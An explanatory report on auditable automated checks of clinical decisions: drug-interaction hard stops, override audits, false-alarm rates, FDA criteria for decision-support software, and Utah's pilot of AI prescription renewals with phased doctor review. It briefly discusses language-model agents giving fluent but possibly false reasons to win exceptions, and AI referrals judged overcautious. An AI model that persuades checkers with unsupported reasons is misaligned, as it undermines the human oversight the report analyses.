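# Auditable automated checks on safety-critical decisions in medicine, aviation and industrial process control

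## What it means to check a decision and to audit the check

Hospitals, airlines and process plants use software to check decisions before or while they take effect. In a hospital, the software may compare a new prescription with rules about doses and drug interactions. On an aircraft it may check the flight path, and in a chemical plant the pressure in a vessel. This is decision support, meaning software that informs, recommends or checks a decision for which a person or another system is responsible. The checker is the component that compares a proposed decision with a protocol and passes, flags or stops it. A protocol is a written set of rules for a class of decisions, such as a clinical guideline, a flight procedure or a plant operating procedure. A check is auditable if a third party can work out afterwards why the decision did or did not go through.

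### A stopped prescription

Warfarin keeps blood from clotting, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP/Sulfa) are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept ordering them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial, begun in August 2006, of a firmer measure. The ordering software stopped the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa".

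Suppose that a doctor there has a patient on warfarin whose immune system is so weak that Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection, is a real danger. She orders TMP/Sulfa to prevent it, and the window opens. She can telephone the pharmacy, or she can enter in the window that the drug is for preventing this pneumonia, in which case the order goes ahead without a pharmacist. She does the latter. A year later, after a complaint about a bleed, an investigator asks why the hospital gave a drug that its own software had stopped. (The patient and the complaint are invented. The alert, its wording and both ways around it are real.)

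To answer, the investigator has to take the check apart.

| Part of the check | In this case | What the investigator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | An order for TMP/Sulfa | Drug, dose, time, and who placed the order |
| Facts | The patient takes warfarin and has weak immunity | What the hospital's files held at that moment, which may differ from what they hold now |
| Protocol | The rule against the pair, with its exceptions | Which version was in force |
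| Comparison | The software matches the order against the patient's drug list | Whether the software applied the rule as its writers meant it |
| Verdict | Order stopped | What the window displayed |
| Override | The doctor enters a reason and proceeds | Whether the reason was true, and whether it was good enough |
| Audit record | Stored traces of all of the above | Whether they are complete and unaltered |

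An override is a recorded decision to proceed against a checker's warning or block, and overrides are likely to give investigators the most trouble. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices around two Boston hospitals. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so it does not represent prescribers in general. To get past an alert, a prescriber had to pick a reason from a list. In 121 cases that the reviewers considered appropriate, the prescriber had picked "will monitor as recommended", but the patients' charts showed the monitoring in only 43. In another 80 cases, the prescriber had chosen "other" and left the explanation blank. A reviewer could find a possible reason in the notes for 70 of these, but it may not be the reason the prescriber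 had at the time.

An accepted recommendation can mislead an investigator too. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert that offered doctors a ready-made order for blood-pressure medication. Doctors went on to sign only about a third of the orders they placed from the alert. A log that recorded only the click would count all of those orders as recommendations followed. An audit record therefore has to include the outcome as well as the facts, rules, versions and reasons, whether or not the law requires logs.

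### Advisory and blocking checks

An advisory check warns the decision-maker but leaves the decision to them. A blocking check prevents the action or replaces it with another. The Boston system had both kinds. Its most serious alerts blocked the prescriber from going on until they discontinued the interacting drug. Middle-grade alerts let the prescriber cancel the order or override the alert by giving a reason, and the lowest-grade alerts appeared without interrupting anyone.

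Clinicians call a blocking check a hard stop. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define it as an alert that either prevents the action or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop lets the doctor continue after giving a reason, and a passive alert needs only an acknowledgement, so both are advisory. The Pennsylvania alert was "nearly" a hard stop because one way around it went through a pharmacist and the other did not. In practice, a check is advisory, rather than a block, if the person whose decision is being checked can override it alone, regardless of how the alert looks.

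The choice matters because a false alarm from an advisory check takes some attention, whereas a false alarm from a block can deprive the patient of treatment. In the Pennsylvania trial, nearly two thousand clinicians worked with either the new alert or the old telephone calls. The alert had the desired effect 57% of the time, against 13.5% for the comparison group. But "desired effect" meant only that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a clinician who gave up on a drug that the patient badly needed would count as a success.

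The investigators learned of four patients who got a drug late or not at all. One waited three days for TMP/Sulfa, two others waited one day and three days for warfarin, and a critically ill patient did not get TMP/Sulfa as a preventive treatment. The hospital's ethics board, which had at first wondered whether it was ethical to deny the comparison group the alert, then ended the trial early. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar leave open whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had yet reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

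That result should not count against alerts in general, because almost all of the 69 studies in a later review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reported better prescribing. The review mentions the Pennsylvania delays as an exception. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". His example of a proper use was blocking a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A block makes sense there because a justified exception is hard to imagine, whereas justified exceptions do occur on the ward with warfarin and TMP/Sulfa.

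### Checking a decision and assuring the checker

A checker could be unfit for use even if everything in the table above is in order for one prescription. Suppose the pharmacy's database gives warfarin a new code, but the interaction rule still refers to the old one. No warning window opens, the order goes through, and the file on that prescription contains nothing unusual. An investigator who looks at single decisions will find the fault only by luck.

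Such faults are common. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* summarises a set of case studies and a survey of chief medical informatics officers, who run these systems. Nearly all health systems had experienced malfunctions, and most of the respondents' systems had done so within the previous year. The causes included software updates, mismatched codes and rules accidentally switched on or off, and the faults often went unnoticed. Checkers can also fire when they should not. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about checking a patient's home medications on admission to hospital, which fired when an outpatient clinician merely opened the patient's record.

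Finding such faults requires testing the whole system before use, monitoring it once it is in use, and comparing what happens with and without the checker. The aim is assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Where the stakes are high, developers and operators may have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for that use, written for review before and during operation.

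The word "argument" therefore has two senses that are easy to confuse. A decision argument is a reason for or against one particular action, produced while the system runs, such as "This patient is at high risk of Pneumocystis pneumonia, so the TMP/Sulfa should go ahead despite the warfarin." It is addressed to whoever must accept or refuse the order, and it can be wrong about this patient without being wrong about any other. A safety-case argument is about the checker, and the people who write it may never hear of the patient. They might argue that the alert is safe enough for these wards because tests show that it fires on every listed drug pair, a pharmacist answers the telephone at all hours, and somebody reviews treatment delays each month.

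Decision arguments can become evidence in a safety case. For example, a year of stored override reasons shows a good deal about whether the alert works, if someone checks them against the charts. But a checker that gives good reasons for each verdict may still be unsafe, because it may miss half the cases it should flag.

### Why obedience to the protocol is not always safe

If protocols were always right, a checker could block every departure from them, and an audit would only need to confirm that it had. There is a respectable case for a checker nearly this strict. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, and he grants that standard procedures have served commercial aviation well. He objects, however, that departures may be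 just as common before safe outcomes, so counting them only where something went wrong proves little. This seems right, though it does not make departures harmless. Following protocol is still a sensible default, and the question is where that default fails.

An automated check can be wrong because the guideline behind it is out of date. The review *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes an assessment that found 13 of 17 clinical guidelines needed updating and estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years. Individual recommendations can go out of date much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations from "living" guidelines, which their writers revise as evidence comes in, and found a median life of 739 days, or 354 days for recommendations about interventions. Evidence changed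 unusually fast during the pandemic, and a short life is partly a sign that the revision process works. Someone must then add each revision to the checker's rules, and until they do, the checker enforces advice that the guideline's writers have dropped.

Protocols can also conflict. Patients on warfarin should not get TMP/Sulfa because the combination can cause bleeding, but some of them are vulnerable patients who need TMP/Sulfa to prevent infection. The Pennsylvania researchers foresaw this and wrote an exception for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia into the alert window. Clinicians used it for just seven alerts, and a critically ill patient still went without preventive TMP/Sulfa. The window also provided for urgent need of the antibiotic but not for urgent need of warfarin, and two of the four patients were waiting for warfarin. Strom and Schinnar do not attribute the delays to the wording,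 but a reviewer would want to check whether it contributed. A similar conflict may explain why, in another study from the 69-study review, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

Rule-writers do not foresee every case. Dekker recounts that the firefighters who died in the Mann Gulch fire of 1949 were the ones who followed the rule to carry their tools everywhere. His longer example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 with 229 people on board. With smoke in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early. The captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. Dekker relies on a newspaper's reconstruction and does not show that the faster descent would have saved anyone. He argues only that the crew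 could not know how badly damaged the aircraft was, or whether they had time for a different plan.

### The problem of justified exceptions

Dekker calls this a double bind. People may cause harm by following a procedure that no longer fits, and then be blamed for being rigid. They may also cause harm, and be blamed, if they depart from the procedure without full knowledge. In his view, more pressure to comply does not help, because people then wait for more evidence before they adapt, and in an emergency the delay may kill them.

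A checker can make the same two errors. It can stop a justified exception or let a bad one through, and making it stricter reduces the second error but increases the first. In the Boston study, reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, so blocking them all would have stopped 338 acceptable drug combinations along with 158 bad ones. By contrast, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. These numbers are rough, because Slight and colleagues' reviewers sorted overrides largely by drug combination, which is itself a kind of protocol and could miss a good reason specific to one patient. Still, no single level of strictness suits both sets of alerts, and even the better choice for each, whether blocking all overrides or allowing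 them all, gets a large minority of cases wrong.

Leaving exceptions entirely to the user does not solve the problem either. Override rates can rise above 90%, and repeated false alarms can lead users to override true alarms out of habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. A hospital also cannot learn much from the override rate alone. An override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, and each would call for a different remedy.

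Neither arrangement examines the reason. The industry association Norsk Industri comes close in *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done” legitimize non-compliance?*, where it says that workers should follow the rules and speak up if they cannot. Speaking up makes a departure from the rules known, so somebody can question it, but it does not settle who judges the answer or by what standard. The Pennsylvania pharmacist examined the doctor's reason by telephone. A checker could do part of this if it could take in the reason, test it against the facts and the protocol, and store the exchange. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* presents a model of this kind, ProCLAIM, for deliberating over safety-critical actions.

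Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through other software. They make the problem more pressing because they can propose actions faster than people can review them and give a fluent reason for each one. Fluency is not evidence that a reason is true, so a checker that granted exceptions for well-worded reasons would accept bad reasons along with good ones.

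## Medicine: checking prescriptions and treatment plans

### From order to override

Suppose a hospital doctor orders apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. In typical hospital software, the doctor picks the drug, strength and frequency from menus, and the ordering system stores each choice as a code. The checker's rules refer only to these codes, so if the doctor types "half dose until Friday" in the comment box, a pharmacist can act on it but the checker cannot.

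For apixaban, the system then retrieves the patient's allergy list, other drugs and a recent measure of kidney function, which matters because weak kidneys let the drug build up in the body. It checks these facts against tables of rules. One table may list pairs of drugs that interact, another the right dose for each level of kidney function, and another the families of drugs that can set off the same allergy. Each match has a severity grade, and the hospital decides which grades block an order and which only trigger a warning.

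A doctor can usually respond to an alert in several ways. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, describes a primary care system that warned of five kinds of drug harm, including kidney damage and dangerous potassium levels. The doctor could go ahead with the order, revise it, stop it or request more laboratory tests. In many systems, a doctor who goes ahead despite an alert must give a reason, which the system stores with the order.

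These checks depend on data that may be missing. The hospital may not know that the patient buys ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding, at the supermarket. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts for apixaban and a similar drug, rivaroxaban, in a large American health system from August 2022 to April 2023. An alert appeared whenever an order departed from the instructions on the drug's label, and 16 of 243 alerts were false because of incomplete data. This rate is low, but it doesn't include alerts that failed to appear because data were missing. If ibuprofen isn't on the patient's drug list, no alert appears and staff have no reason to look for one.

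### Turning a guideline into rules

Guideline writers write for doctors, who can fill in what a sentence leaves out. A programmer has to turn each recommendation into a condition that a computer can test. The programmer must choose which stored data represents each term, set limits, and decide how old a test result may be and what happens if there isn't one.

Two rules proposed in Utah show how unclear wording can undermine an automated check. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from the officials who oversee a trial of automated prescription renewals, proposes that patients on apixaban should have "current laboratory values" on file before a renewal. A programmer cannot test for this without knowing how old a "current" value may be. The rule for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill that can upset the body's salts, is more exact and requires a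 set of basic blood tests "on file within 30 days of the first refill". But this could mean 30 days before or after the refill, and if it means after, the first refill could go out with no test. A doctor who was unsure would ask, but a programmer may pick one reading, which then applies to every patient.

The officials also want patients on apixaban to see a doctor at about day 90. No sensible doctor would stop the drug because the appointment was on day 95. But a checker needs a cut-off, and if it blocks renewals from day 91, patients who are a few days late lose their protection against clots.

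Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, ran into a different limit. It built decision trees into its patient records to remind clinicians what to do about some common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), such rules struggled with the wide variety of cases that a Penda clinician sees in a day. Penda could have written more rules, but each new rule can conflict with the old ones, especially for patients with several diseases. (Some researchers have built guideline systems that treat these conflicts as arguments to be weighed.)

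Carefully designed alerts can also have faults. The developers of the apixaban alerts worked in several stages with the people who would use them, but still found two situations in which an alert was badly designed or did not work as intended. They fixed both quickly, which they credit to close monitoring.

### Why a good rule can produce mostly false alarms

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors place 10,000 orders, of which 50 are harmful. A rule flags 45 of the harmful orders but also 950 safe ones.

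| | Harmful orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 950 | 995 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,000 | 9,005 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 995 alerts, or 4.5%, are right, even though the rule catches 90% of the harmful orders and raises no alert on just over 90% of the safe ones. This is because there are 199 safe orders for every harmful one, so even a modest error rate among the safe orders produces far more alerts than the harmful orders do. If the hospital applied a rule with the same error rates only to patients for whom one order in 20 was harmful, about a third of the alerts would be right. Narrowing a rule to patients at high risk, such as those with weak kidneys, therefore usually helps more than making the wording of its alerts more alarming.

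A doctor in this hospital sees about 21 false alarms for every true one and may well stop reading the alerts, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attribute the modest results of earlier systems for preventing drug interactions to prescribers' low response to alerts.

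But a high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. A perfect doctor in the invented hospital would override all 950 false alarms and none of the true ones, a rate of 95%. A doctor who overrode 95% of alerts at random, without reading them, would let through about 43 of the 45 harmful orders that the rule had caught. Some hospitals do see override rates above 90%, and either kind of doctor could produce them. Somebody has to read the charts to find out whether the overrides were justified, and the Boston and kidney-drug studies suggest that the answer varies by type of alert.

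Override rates also don't count the five harmful orders that set off no alert. To find such orders, a hospital has to enter known dangerous orders for made-up patients and see which ones set off no alert. Strom and Schinnar noted in 2011 that the Leapfrog Group, an American employers' organisation, had called on the federal government to require testing and monitoring of hospital ordering systems. A fair test also needs safe orders, including some that look dangerous. If the invented hospital tested only dangerous orders, its rule would score 90% and the test would miss all 950 false alarms.

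Systems are also hard to compare across studies because researchers count different things. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* includes a trial in Paris that counted dispensing errors, one in Limoges that counted treatment failures with an anti-rejection drug, and one in Quebec that counted prescribing problems. A checker could reduce prescribing problems without improving any patient's health.

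### The trial of a near-block

If doctors ignore warnings, a hospital can make the warnings harder to ignore. The Pennsylvania trial tried this with warnings against prescribing warfarin and TMP/Sulfa together, which should have been a favourable case. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter" in a Penn Medicine press release.

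*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) is the full report of the trial. The investigators randomly assigned clinicians at two hospitals, 985 to the new alert and 986 to the existing telephone calls. Almost all were doctors in training, and the rest were nurse practitioners. The trial was planned to last seven months. At the ethics board's insistence, the investigators checked every month for patients who had received TMP/Sulfa late or whose warfarin had been stopped by mistake.

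During the trial, clinicians placed 8,826 orders for one drug or the other. The alert appeared 194 times, and clinicians in the comparison group placed 148 orders that would have triggered it. The odds of reordering the drug within ten minutes were 88% lower with the alert, after adjusting for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person.

The 57% success rate is a share of alerts, not patients. The 194 alerts went to 55 clinicians and concerned 52 patients, so many were repeats. The effect was also strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. A hospital that tested such an alert for only three months would probably overestimate its long-term effect.

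Of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert, four, or about one in 13, had delayed or missing treatment. This rate is a better measure of the harm than four among thousands of orders, because most of those orders never triggered the alert. The investigators considered these delays likely or certain consequences of the alert. However, Strom and Schinnar give no matching count for the comparison group, and a pharmacist's telephone call can also delay a drug, so it is unclear how many more delays the alert caused than the old practice did.

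After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The call changed fewer orders than the alert did, but a pharmacist can consider reasons that the rule did not anticipate.

### A language model as the reviewer

A language model can also respond to a case that no rule covers, and Penda turned to one after its decision trees fell short. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that Penda saw some improvement in care after its first version, a "copilot", gave clinicians feedback on their work. But Penda concluded that the tool needed to step in at the key moments of a visit without causing alert fatigue, and that getting clinicians to use it would require working closely with them. Penda then developed AI Consult, the version the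 2025 study examines.

Penda was right to worry about alert fatigue, because the arithmetic of false alarms is the same for a language model as for a rule. If one treatment decision in 200 is harmful, and a model flags 90% of the harmful decisions and just under 10% of the sound ones, then 4.5% of its flags are correct, as in the invented hospital. The model may provide a good explanation with each flag, which helps a clinician dismiss the wrong ones faster but could also make them more persuasive.

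Language models are also harder to audit than rule-based checks. When a rule-based check raises an objection, an investigator can look up the rule behind it. A language model has no such rule, so the hospital has to keep the exact text the model received, its reply and the model version. Even then, the reply may not explain why the model objected to this patient's treatment and not to a similar one.

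### Automated renewals in Utah

A pilot program in Utah reverses the roles in the systems described so far, where software checks a person's decisions. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has proposed whether to renew patients' prescriptions, and doctors have checked its proposals. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules against the company. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

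The software may renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban but not warfarin.

To get a renewal, patients prove their identity and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name matches, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, which holds records of drugs dispensed by pharmacies. Patients then answer questions about why they take the drug, whether it works, and their side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and blood tests. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

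The software must refer a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. If the software cannot read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.

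### How doctors review the renewals

Under the agreement, doctors review less as the pilot goes on. A newer Utah pilot follows the same pattern. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the pilot's app, from the company Nolla Health, which writes first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels.

| Phase | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions |
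|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients: a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 100 patients: a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes out |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients: a doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 400 patients: a doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, every week |
| Three | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | A doctor reviews at least 10% each month |

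In phase one, a doctor must approve each of the software's renewals before it reaches the patient. From phase two on, a bad renewal can reach the patient before any doctor sees it, unless the software refers the case to a doctor or a pharmacist objects. In phase three, the chance that the monthly sample will catch a given bad renewal is at most one in ten.

Phase one is also too small to show that serious harm is rare. Even if none of the 250 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate there is still about a 5% chance (0.988^250) that all 250 would escape harm. With 1,250 unharmed patients, the upper limit would still be about 0.24%. There are also 192 drugs on the list, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug, and some drugs could reach phase two without a doctor having reviewed a single renewal.

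Press accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much better test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker. The agreement itself lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark on any of them for moving to the next phase. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, an April 2026 letter from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, officials say only that the software must show "consistent safety" first.

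### What the first results show

According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, doctors accepted about 66 renewals and wanted more information about another 6. They thought about 19 of the 28 referrals were right and the other 9 were too cautious.

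A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the software's favor, because the second review could raise the original 91% but not lower it. The State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, give a fairer comparison. In them, officials report that the reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other.

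That is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor would not know about it either, and the two would agree. The state has started an independent review, which would be more convincing if its doctors spoke to some of the patients directly.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where doctors disagreed with the software, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, because it planned to measure most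 benefits in later phases.

### The facts that the software lacks

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request may be a chance to notice a patient getting worse. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review answers the objection for phase one, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases.

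The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed part of the objection in its memorandum of May 2026. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but it does not reliably show the patient's blood pressure, kidney tests, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office concedes that these facts matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It still recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or speak to a doctor, and record the reason if they decline.

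One of the office's two main arguments for this is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. In Utah, a pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's records, and busy practices approve refills with little review. This is a fair point, since a strict requirement would shut out many patients with no regular doctor, and patients who run out of medicine come to harm too. But the office points out that a pharmacist at least meets the patient.

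The other argument is that the missing records matter less because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. The office cites metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. It later proposes laboratory tests for patients on apixaban and chlorthalidone, which are also on the list.

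The office's other proposals are stricter. It wants to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. These questions address the right danger, but they depend on the patient noticing and reporting symptoms. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

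### What an investigator could recover

The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point in the software and make the logs available for review. A second language model also reviews every conversation for errors. Each month the company must tell the state how many renewals the software approved and refused and how often doctors agreed, and send a random sample of cases with names removed. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Nothing requires it to contact patients later to check for harm, so its reports might omit a patient who bled and went to a hospital elsewhere.

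The agreement also exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, and it sets no period for keeping the logs. The logs might fully explain why the software renewed a patient's apixaban, but the company might no longer have them if an investigator asked a year later.

The investigator would also need to know which version of the software made the decision. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals the doctors found too cautious. State officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the company tunes the system, the 91% agreement rate will describe software that is no longer in use, and the company's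 agreement with the state does not require a changed version to return to phase one.

In July 2026 Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal (Origo, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). By then the state had approved a second renewal pilot, from the company August AI. Its design is similar, but the software also screens patients for suicidal thoughts before it renews a drug (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

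## Medicine: what regulators and health services require

Utah could agree not to enforce its own licensing rules against Doctronic, but a state cannot waive federal law on medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces that law, and companies need its permission to sell most of the riskier devices. Many makers of decision-support software don't need permission, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device. European law differs on which software counts as a device, and in England a hospital has its own safety duties when it installs a checker.

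### When decision support is not a device

In the US, software for clinicians is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
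3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The criteria are law, but the guidance is only the agency's current view and is not legally binding.

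Whether software is regulated depends largely on the form of the data it receives. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, whereas a stream of readings from a wearable glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, but it treats even five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor as a pattern. A doctor's written report of an abnormal heart rhythm is medical information, so a checker that reads the report can fall outside regulation, while one that finds the same abnormality in the heart trace cannot.

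The exclusion covers only software that advises professionals, so software that advises patients is a device. It also does not cover software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement.

### What the clinician must be able to review

The review criterion matters most for an auditable checker, because it makes a product's legal status depend on whether its user can see the reasons for a recommendation. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling (the manual and other material that comes with it) disclose four things:

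- what the product is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- in plain language, how the method works, what data the developer relied on and how well it did in validation studies
- for each patient, the facts that bear on the recommendation, and any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected

Most of this describes the checker in general. Only the last item would help an investigator with a single decision, such as the renewal of one patient's apixaban. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the conditions in a guideline.

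Two of the agency's examples show that whether software is a device can depend on what it discloses to the clinician, even though the calculation could be identical in both. One product ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It is not a device, because it gives the clinician the full study reports, shows which studies best match the patient, and adds the warnings from the drugs' labels. Another product ranks depression treatments in much the same way but leaves out all three, so it is a device.

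Software trained on a large dataset still counts as a device if clinicians cannot see the basis for its suggestions. In another of the agency's examples, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest what to do after a mammogram. The software is a device because clinicians cannot tell which facts it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables drove the result.

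A rule-based checker can meet the review criterion fairly easily by showing the rule, its source and the facts that triggered it. This is harder for a language model, because its developer may be able to describe in general terms how it trained the model but not show why the model flagged a particular prescription. FDA's guidance lists AI among the methods a developer may have to describe, so the law firm Covington slightly overstates the gap when it calls the guidance "silent on AI". But Covington is right that the agency does not explain how a product built on generative AI could meet the criteria.

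Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents* suggests that FDA's new guidance may let developers give less detail about proprietary algorithms. FDA now tells developers to put the facts that matter most for the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader. This is sensible given alert fatigue, but it lets developers decide which facts matter most.

### What changed in January 2026

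The previous guidance, from 2022, annoyed much of the industry. It interpreted the plural "recommendations" in the law to mean that software had to offer a list of options, even where only one made clinical sense. According to the National Law Review, a group called the CDS Coalition petitioned the agency in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The agency refused in January 2025, defending its positions, but loosened some of them a year later.

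In the 6 January 2026 version of its guidance, FDA still holds that software fails the recommendation criterion if it gives one specific output or directive. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It could reverse this policy without a new law. The policy covers, for example, software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but not if the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

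Covington points out that the agency does not tell developers how to judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap because that question is often in dispute, as it was with warfarin and TMP/Sulfa.

The agency also changed its grounds for objecting to software for urgent decisions. In 2022 it treated urgency as a reason to fail the recommendation criterion. It now places urgency under the review criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. On 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete a leftover mention of urgency from two pages. Switching criteria makes little practical difference, because urgent software remains a device either way. Greenberg Traurig notes that some of the agency's examples suggest such software still fails the recommendation criterion.

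Software that predicts a patient's risk of "future cardiovascular events" can benefit from the new leniency, but software that predicts the same events over the next 24 hours cannot. The agency has not made clear exactly where urgency begins, so a developer whose product predicts events over the next week has to guess whether it qualifies.

### Two products under the four criteria

The same hospital software may include a drug-interaction alert and a sepsis alarm that both use the same patient record. The alarm searches the record for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

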